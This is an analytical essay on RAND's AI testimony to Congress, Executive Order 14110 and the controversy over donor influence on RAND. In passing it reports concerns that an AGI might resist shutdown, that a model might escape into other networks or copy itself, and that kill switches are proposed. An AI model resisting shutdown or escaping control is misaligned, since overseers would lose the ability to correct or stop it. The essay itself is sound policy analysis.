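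He told the senators that "the very technology that we develop" for benign use "can be stolen and misused by others", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). In RAND's video about the testimony, he said that AI-made cyber and biological weapons with no reliable defenses against them kept him up at night.

### The House hearing of June 2023

Matheny's fullest exchange with lawmakers and other witnesses came on June 22, before the House Science Committee. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) kept his earlier thresholds for chips and parameters but set the one for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. The change from 10²⁷ bit operations may be smaller than it looks. US export rules for chips multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each one. On that measure, the earlier threshold equals about 6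 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers. Matheny did not explain either figure.

The thresholds for chips and training runs fit together poorly. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 1,000 of them running at full speed would reach the training threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years

Few companies would train one model for that long, so a company with 1,000 chips would have to report them even though it could hardly carry out a reportable training run. The lower threshold might still be useful if officials wanted to know who could combine several clusters.

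Matheny added a request for risk assessments before companies trained very large models and safety tests before they released them. He argued that safety was good for business, saying that government testing had helped American aircraft and medicines win customers' trust. A major AI accident, he said, could cause the country to lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

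The chairman, Frank Lucas, asked whether Congress should regulate particular uses of AI or restrict it more broadly. According to the hearing transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest* (2023), Matheny replied that people may not know in advance how a large general-purpose model will be used, so the model itself needs testing. He thought federal contracts could be one of the strongest ways to require such testing. A cloud company that wanted government business would have to make all its customers test their large models, including customers with no government work.

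Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the online library of AI models, preferred that governments regulate particular uses of AI. He compared AI to software, which they regulate in cars or banks rather than in general.

Matheny and Delangue disagreed most clearly about open models. Matheny wanted mandatory testing before anyone published the largest ones, because afterward society would be "unable to take it back". Delangue answered that secrecy slows the United States more than China. He argued that America led in AI because its researchers had shared their work, and that openness let universities and nonprofits find faults that a company might miss. Representative Ted Lieu was unconvinced, and asked how the country could lead if its competitors copied everything.

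Delangue had a commercial interest in openness, since his company hosts open models. He was also defending more than Matheny wanted to restrict. He said companies mostly used smaller, specialized models, which Matheny's rule would not have applied to. They were in conflict over the few developers able to publish a very large model. If such a model is dangerous, Matheny's point about irreversibility is strong, whatever China does. Delangue's examples showed the benefits of sharing research, but not that publishing a dangerous model would be worth the risk.

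Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI at Harvard, thought the committee should concentrate on existing harms. She cited a faulty algorithm that had kept people of color off kidney transplant lists, and said that scenarios like *The Terminator* were "very, very far" away. But she too wanted more outside testing, with legal protection for the testers. Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny founded, warned against letting fear of China prevent oversight. He noted that China's leaders were themselves restricting chatbots because they might give politically embarrassing answers.

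Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the choice between licensing, which requires a company to get permission, and registration, which only requires it to make itself known. She doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system. Chowdhury suggested that licensing might apply only above a certain scale, so that students could still experiment. Matheny did not address the question, but his proposed reporting rules were much closer to registration.

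### Alstott and the power to stop a release

Jeff Alstott went further on September 19, 2023, telling a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that existing AI was "already capable of assisting non-state actors" with attacks that would cause pandemics. Without safeguards, he said, AI would eventually allow one person to start a pandemic that killed millions.

Some of his six recommendations were modified versions of Matheny's. He suggested a reporting threshold of 10,000 chips, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just under four months at full speed. This threshold fits Matheny's figure for training runs much better than 1,000 chips did. He also wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check their customers' identities and to screen longer sequences for signs of a pathogen.

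His main addition was a power to stop AI development. Independent assessors would examine a frontier model before training, during training and just before release, and could hold it back until the developer fixed any serious problem. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. In answer to a question, he said the government could give a model "a green light or a red light". He did not call this licensing, but developers would need permission to proceed.

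Senator Maggie Hassan, the chair, said that a researcher had recently got instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI for $800 and a few hours' work. When she asked about the danger, Alstott was more cautious than in his opening statement. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), he said RAND was still "in the process of identifying what the size of that risk is today". RAND had not finished its experiment comparing teams with and without AI, and he would not discuss interim results.

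The final results, in January 2024, showed no significant difference between the teams' plans. This does not strictly contradict Alstott, since AI can "assist" an attacker without being any better than a search engine. But a senator could easily have understood him to mean that AI had already made such attacks easier, and RAND did not have the evidence for that.

Alstott also argued that information was the last barrier to a biological attack. He said a nuclear bomb needs rare material even if the design is known, whereas human cells can manufacture a virus. Murdick, testifying beside him, had said in his opening statement that the information barrier was already extremely low, so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott also wanted screening, so they could support the same policy even if they disagreed about how much AI added to the danger.

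Senator Mitt Romney, who said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI and understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, asked who would be in charge. Alstott answered that existing agencies could handle most AI, with the Department of Transportation, for example, handling self-driving cars. But he said no agency had clear authority to step in if a company were about to release a system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He suggested that a new agency or one of three existing departments could hold that authority.

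### A quieter period, and Mitre's testimony

RAND's witnesses said much less to Congress about AI in 2024. That February, RAND's Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified on how China's military might use generative AI for propaganda, but he spoke to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *New RAND Testimonies* (2026) lists only one appearance before Congress on AI, by Mitre, from June 2024 to early April 2026. Its only 2026 entry by then concerned disability payments for veterans. RAND Europe submitted written evidence on AI to British lawmakers and the European Commission in July 2025.

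Mitre testified on March 25, 2025, to the same Armed Services subcommittee that Matheny had addressed two years earlier. The hearing was about using AI for military cyber operations, and the other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, companies that sell AI to governments. Mitre set out the five national security problems and suggested that the Pentagon use them to judge its next defense strategy. He did not ask for any new rules on AI companies in his written statement.

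The chairman, Mike Rounds, opened the questioning by saying that the United States could not slow down. Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that the country should stay at the forefront and recommended three steps for the government. Officials should understand what current AI can do, so that a private company's breakthrough does not surprise them. The armed forces should experiment with AI and look for military uses, including possible routes to a decisive weapon. The government should also prepare plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. RAND later ended its video of the testimony with this answer.

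Senator Jacky Rosen asked how to design guardrails that would not stifle innovation. Mitre supported testing whether new models could carry out cyberattacks or help nonexperts design biological weapons. On whether the results should lead to regulation, he replied, "I defer to Government for specific thoughts on that", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Dan Tadross of Scale AI warned that models often score too well on public tests because they have already seen the questions, so his company was writing new ones for the Pentagon.

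Mitre also addressed safety. When Rounds asked about weapons that act without human approval, Mitre raised the possibility of kill switches and of cutting a model off if it escaped into other networks. He also said that government and industry had no regular, secure place to discuss where the technology was heading. These were measures for the Pentagon to build or arrange itself, whereas Matheny had asked the same subcommittee to have the Pentagon impose reporting and security requirements on companies.

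### Changes in language and evidence

The table compares the prepared statements of 2023 and 2025, using Alstott's spoken version.

| Term | March 2023 | April 2023 | June 2023 | September 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic" or "extinction" | No | No | No | No | No |
| AGI | No | No | No | Only as "progressively more general intelligence" | Throughout |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | No | Yes |
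| China | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of the five statements contains the word "catastrophic", even though RAND was building a research program on catastrophic risk. Hassan used the word at Alstott's hearing, but Alstott spoke of pandemics and irreversible damage. Matheny, who had published on human extinction in 2007, did not mention it. Concrete dangers were probably easier for senators to act on.

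The emphasis on China in Matheny's testimony varied. In March and April 2023, he wrote that the United States led the world in AI but that China might overtake it. In June he repeated that the United States led, but followed it with the danger of an American accident. He was then addressing a science committee rather than national security committees, and was recommending safety tests.

The clearest change is that AGI and loss of control went from getting almost no attention to being central. The closest RAND had come to the subject earlier was in June, when Matheny requested research on AI agents that would keep to a set of values in every situation. By 2025 RAND had an AGI program, which Mitre helped found.

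RAND's witnesses asked for stronger demands on companies during 2023, moving from considering a framework in March to a power to block releases in September. By 2025, RAND's testimony no longer included such requests. One likely reason is the change of president, since Rosen noted that the new administration had complained that guardrails might inhibit innovation. Another is Mitre's background in defense planning. Because he was RAND's only witness in 2025, the two explanations can't be separated. His silence about reporting rules does not mean that RAND's researchers had abandoned them, since Somani and colleagues suggested later that year that governments consider mandatory reporting of loss-of-control incidents.

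The evidence behind the claims also varied:

| Claim | Support at the time |
|---|---|
| China and Russia were pursuing military AI (March and April 2023) | RAND's 2020 study by Morgan and colleagues |
| The United States led in AI (March, April and June 2023) | An index from Stanford University |
| AI might help design pathogens worse than natural ones (March 2023) | Judgment, with no study cited |
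| Safety testing would strengthen American industry (June 2023) | A comparison with aviation, cars and medicines |
| AI could already assist an attack that causes a pandemic (September 2023) | RAND's own experiment was unfinished |
| Adopting a technology matters more than inventing it (March 2025) | Michael Horowitz's 2010 book on military innovation |
| AGI might resist being turned off (March 2025) | Earlier Senate testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio |

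The claims about foreign armed forces and past technologies had the best support, while those about how AI might harm large numbers of people relied mostly on judgment. In his written testimony, Mitre cited another witness's testimony for the danger that an AGI would resist shutdown. He also drew on his own paper with Predd, which is based on reasoning rather than measurements. The warnings may still be right, but apart from the experiment Alstott mentioned, the witnesses told senators little about which claims RAND had tested.

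### What became of the recommendations

Several of the 2023 proposals became federal policy. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested in April, to require companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure he had given in June. In a later letter, the Senate Commerce Committee's ranking member questioned RAND's role in drafting the order.

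The order did not fully match Matheny's proposals. Its threshold for computing clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier calculation, or a hundred times Matheny's number. Matheny had wanted cloud companies to check all customers who trained large models, but the order asked for rules covering only foreign customers, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The order required developers to report their safety test results but gave officials no general power to stop a release.

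In 2024, the Biden administration issued a DNA screening framework for buyers who used federal research money. Alstott had wanted a universal requirement. The framework would not have covered a terrorist spending private money, but a supplier that screened every order to keep its government-funded customers might still have caught the purchase.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Because Congress had not written the reporting requirement into a statute, the revocation ended it. In May 2025 he also ordered officials to revise or replace the DNA framework. California reused the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations in a 2025 law that requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

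Mitre's advice has a closer counterpart in federal law. The defense authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including AGI, and on the risks of adopting it. Mitre had told the subcommittee that the Pentagon was failing to look a few years ahead. Others were giving similar advice, so the resemblance does not prove that his testimony led to the provision. Creating a committee was also much easier than doing what Alstott had asked. It allowed officials to study the subject but gave them no power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

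## The dispute over RAND's influence and independence

RAND's witnesses testified publicly in 2023, and its researchers privately advised the White House on Executive Order 14110. Politico reported the private advice in December, and critics accused RAND of bringing its donors' fears about AI into federal policy. RAND replied that donors cannot influence its findings.

### RAND's part in the order

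In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) discussed the story with Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who broke it. Bordelon had found that RAND staff shaped parts of the order, and that some of them had joined RAND from the Biden administration the year before. Senator Ted Cruz later summarized the reporting in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Cruz wrote that RAND's "senior information scientist" (Alstott's title) and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had worked mainly on section 4, which covers the safety and security of AI, including reports on frontier models and the screening of synthetic DNA.

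RAND has described its role in the order in different ways. According to Cruz, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny openly said that RAND had helped draft it. A spokesperson later said that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis at policymakers' request, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*.

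These statements can all be true. Matheny could have left the work to Alstott and others, and recommendations can include suggested wording. RAND agrees that its researchers helped, but it is unclear how much of the order's text came from them. Only a comparison of their drafts with the final order could answer that.

The claim of "no role" is true only in a narrow sense, because Matheny had publicly proposed both the legal basis for the reporting rule and the figure of 10²⁶ operations. But the White House could have taken both from his testimony, so the overlap does not prove that RAND wrote those lines.

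### The reporting threshold

According to the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very large models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, including any on whether a model could copy itself or make biological weapons easier to get.

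Until the department set its own conditions, the rule applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Engineers commonly estimate this number as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations if its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.

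The rule lasted less than 15 months. In *Executive Order 14148*, Trump (2025) revoked the order and 77 other Biden orders and memoranda on his first day back in office. He gave only general reasons for the whole list and did not mention RAND, so the text is not evidence that the controversy over RAND led to the revocation.

### The claim about six recommendations

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He was referring to Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The table compares Alstott's recommendations with section 4 of the order.

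| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in section 4 |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Report clusters about ten times as large; planned rules on identity covered foreign customers only |
| Make frontier developers protect their models from theft | Make them report what protection they use |
| Have independent assessors examine frontier models and hold back unsafe ones | Make developers report test results |
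| Give companies and agencies a safe harbor for sharing safety problems | None; an advisory board on AI security comes closest |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines check their customers | Encourage sellers to screen customers, and make federally funded researchers buy from those that do |
| Screen all synthetic DNA longer than about 50 base pairs | Encourage screening in the same way, with no stated length |

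Section 4 covers the subjects of five recommendations but adopts none in full. The order mostly calls for information where Alstott had recommended requirements, and it omits his most far-reaching request, the power to stop a release. Cruz was right that the order resembled RAND's public advice, but "captures all six" overstates the resemblance. If RAND's staff wrote much of section 4, they either proposed something milder than Alstott's testimony or failed to get the stronger version adopted.

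### Whether donors set the agenda

By the time of the order, Open Philanthropy was paying for much of Washington's expertise on AI. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described Open Philanthropy's grants to several think tanks, as well as a fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that placed AI advisers in Senate offices, federal agencies and RAND. Matheny later sat on Horizon's board. Critics feared that lawmakers would hear the same warning from many advisers without realizing that one funder supported them all.

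Bordelon told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy often set few conditions beyond the area it wanted a group to study. But he thought so much money was still hard to refuse, and that it discouraged skeptics from publicly criticizing the focus on existential risk. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a researcher on AI and biosecurity asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One such case is weak evidence that skeptics generally stay silent, though it is hard to count people who are afraid to speak.

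The same researcher complained that Washington had skipped research on the question "Is there risk?" The complaint was fair for much of the debate in 2023, but RAND was then investigating that question in its red-team study of biological attacks.

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that "strict guidelines" stop any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. RAND's *Research Integrity* lists the main safeguards as training staff, screening projects for conflicts of interest, and disclosing who paid for published research.

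The timing partly supports RAND. Matheny asked senators to consider a regulatory framework for AI in March 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy's first large gift to RAND, so the money did not give him the idea. More likely, the donors chose a leader who already shared their concerns. Even without changing anyone's mind, such gifts let people with one view hire more staff and write more papers than people with another.

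### Objections inside RAND

Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting at which employees raised concerns about RAND's work on AI. Some worried that since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a means of putting the ideas of effective altruism into policy.

RAND employees who work on subjects other than AI had reason to care about the dispute. Agencies hire RAND partly because both political parties take its research seriously. If one program gains a reputation for advocacy, RAND's studies of unrelated subjects, such as military housing or school funding, may also lose credibility.

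The recording is good evidence that some employees objected, who knew RAND's habits better than outside critics did. It does not show how many agreed with them, or that anyone had changed a finding to please a donor. RAND told them, as it told outsiders, that its funding had no effect on its recommendations. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny considers a wide range of views essential to sound policy analysis.

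### Whether extinction displaces present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress had so little patience for technology that it might act on AI only once. In that case, he argued, passing a law about catastrophe would keep it from passing one about discrimination.

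Hiday replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. A large research organization can do both, but that does not address Venkatasubramanian's point, which was about the attention of Congress.

The executive order is a poor example of displacement, because outside section 4 it also dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy and competition. Congress is harder to judge, because it passed no broad AI law on either kind of harm in the three years after the order. The complaint also only partly fits RAND's testimony. The prepared statements from 2023 never mentioned extinction, but they gave far more space to pandemics and cyberattacks than to biased algorithms.

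RAND's agenda has since broadened. The November 2026 report by Sytsma and colleagues is about unemployment and failing institutions, and Fox News noted RAND's warnings about people using chatbots as therapists. A spokesperson said in 2025 that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches AI. This is true of RAND as a whole, but it does not fit well with a program that has published a study of human extinction.

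### Whether the rules favor large companies

Raji also feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would secure a licensing system that only a few companies could afford, which would entrench "existing monopolies". She named OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had links to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He promised to give any profits to charity, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to his charitable organization.

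Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and leave smaller ones alone. A rough calculation supports him on the reporting rule. If one chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaching the threshold takes:

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours

At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $56 million, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A start-up with a $5 million budget would have had nothing to report. This exemption from reporting would have helped fewer small companies as computing got cheaper. If prices halved every two years, the same training run would cost $14 million after four years. However, the order let the Commerce Department change the threshold.

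Licensing, by contrast, requires a company to pay for an assessment and wait for the result. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would add 9 percent to the cost of a $56 million training run but only 0.5 percent to that of a $1 billion one. Raji's objection is therefore much stronger against Alstott's proposal to hold back unsafe models than against the order Biden signed. The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

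Alstott told senators that oversight would make American products more trustworthy and that early testing would save companies money by catching problems while they were cheap to fix. Neither point is about competition between large and small companies.

Alstott had already promoted licensing in private. On April 19, 2023, the day Matheny testified to the Armed Services subcommittee, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said that Alstott had wanted privacy because the document was unfinished.

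Matheny himself joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company, in September 2023, the month before the order. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That addresses personal profit, but a trustee with no financial stake can still feel loyal to the company. Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he did so to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work.

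### The House letter on research quality

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement science agency. The order had led NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, which planned to fund research by outside groups. The signatories included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, who had both heard Matheny testify in June.

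Science Committee leaders complained that AI safety research findings were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). They also wrote that researchers in the field disagreed over basic definitions. They wanted NIST to award money openly, hold its partners to normal scientific standards, and brief the committee on its plans.

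The letter did not name the groups that NIST intended to fund. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND was one of them, citing an anonymous AI researcher and an anonymous policy specialist at a large technology company. Lucas's spokesperson said that NIST had told committee staff on November 2 about planned grants to two outside groups, with no sign of a competition, but would not say whether RAND was one of them. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

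In a footnote, the lawmakers did cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. This was probably the preliminary paper that Mouton, Lucas and Guest had published in October. If so, the criticism was reasonable, because the paper came out before the experiment's main results.

RAND has its own reviewers, but a journal's editor can reject a paper that the authors' employer likes. A policy specialist told Politico that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks. That criticism was largely fair in 2023, but RAND has since built several benchmarks for biology.

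### The Cruz letter

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration protect large AI companies and control speech. A few months earlier, he had opened an inquiry into federal AI staff whose salaries came from outside organizations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024).

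To link RAND to AI companies, Cruz cited Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust, which he had given up nine months before, and Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and some of it went to OpenAI.

On speech, he pointed to two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, awarded in September 2021 and June 2022, before Matheny became president. He also cited a 2023 RAND report that discussed tracking false information in virtual worlds, and an April 2024 paper that suggested the government could set basic requirements for how AI platforms moderate content. Opponents of such rules could fairly object to the paper. But none of this evidence shows that RAND asked a company to remove posts, and the reporting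 rule in section 4 did not regulate what companies' models could output.

Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in the order and to name everyone who had worked on it. He also asked about federal money for work on AI or misinformation and requested a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). His question about who drafted what was the most useful part of the letter, because a full public answer would have settled much of the dispute.

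### Attacks since 2025

After Trump returned to office, critics turned from the order to Matheny's career. Fox News quoted a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior officials could "wield incredible influence". He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks that advise the government. An anonymous former Defense Department official accused him of placing people who shared his fears of AI in such jobs ever since. RAND's spokesperson said Matheny simply wanted talented young people to enter public service.

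The speech is better evidence than the anonymous accusation because it shows, in Matheny's own words, that he saw public service as a way to advance the movement's aims. But he said so openly, and people of every political view join governments to change policy. Hiring researchers for their beliefs rather than their ability would be a greater concern, but the speech cannot show whether he did that.

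The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported findings from government records about Matheny's time in the White House, before he joined RAND. Matheny had founded CSET, a center at Georgetown, and he hired Ben Buchanan from there under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Open Philanthropy had paid for nearly all of CSET's work. Buchanan helped design the controls on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

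The government repaid the salary, so the arrangement was not a gift from a donor to the White House. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. The records show that few people moved between these institutions, but they contain nothing about RAND's research.

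Members of the administration also attacked the wider movement. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of the technology on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, in Fortune). The attacks continued into September 2026, when critics of the administration called them a distraction from the public's own growing worry about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

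Yet by then Trump had returned to part of Biden's approach. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order asking companies to let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before the companies share them with other partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, though the reviews are voluntary and mainly concern cyberattacks. The administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. This weakens the claim that only effective altruism's donors wanted the government to inspect frontier models, since an administration hostile to the movement found its own reasons to do so.

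### Influence over questions and over answers

Several of RAND's best-known results did not confirm the danger from AI, which is evidence against the claim that a donor controlled its findings. Three months after Biden's order, Mouton and colleagues reported that LLMs had not significantly helped their teams to plan biological attacks. Vermeer's team found that AI would have great difficulty causing extinction, and Vermeer argued against halting its development, to the dismay of the Existential Risk Observatory. RAND researchers also criticized the plan for deterrence by sabotage that Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, although his Center for AI Safety had a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

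These cases make direct control of the findings unlikely. They do not rule out subtler pressure, because outsiders do not see the studies that RAND never started or chose not to publish. RAND has also published less reassuring work, in which Brent and McKelvey argued that existing models had already increased the risk of biological weapons. A better test would compare donor-funded and government-funded studies of the same question by researchers who began with similar views.

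Donors' own records provide much stronger evidence that donors influence the questions RAND studies. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy listed its gift to Alstott's center under its "focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". But its control was loose. Open Philanthropy also counted the October 2023 gift as work on AI risk, yet Matheny spent part of it on RAND's graduate school and a center for China studies.

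A funder can change a debate by choosing which questions researchers study, even if every answer is honest. Suppose RAND publishes ten studies of AI in a year, and a gift pays for four more about catastrophe. If two of the four find a serious danger and two do not, officials still hear much more about catastrophe than before, and nothing new about biased hiring software.

RAND has always let its sponsors choose the questions it studies. But unlike a government agency, which answers to elected officials, Open Philanthropy answers to the couple who fund it. Its influence is therefore most troubling where nobody funds research on competing questions. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had a stronger case about Washington as a whole, where one funder supported many of the experts, than about RAND alone.

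RAND's safeguards also apply only to its published research, which anyone can read and criticize, and RAND influences policy in other ways. Alstott's licensing proposal was not a RAND report, congressional testimony is not a research publication, and the drafts for the White House were private. RAND could narrow this gap by publishing any text its researchers write for an executive order, along with the source of their funding, once the president has signed the order. Officials might then ask for less help, since some would not want the public to know that RAND wrote their first draft.
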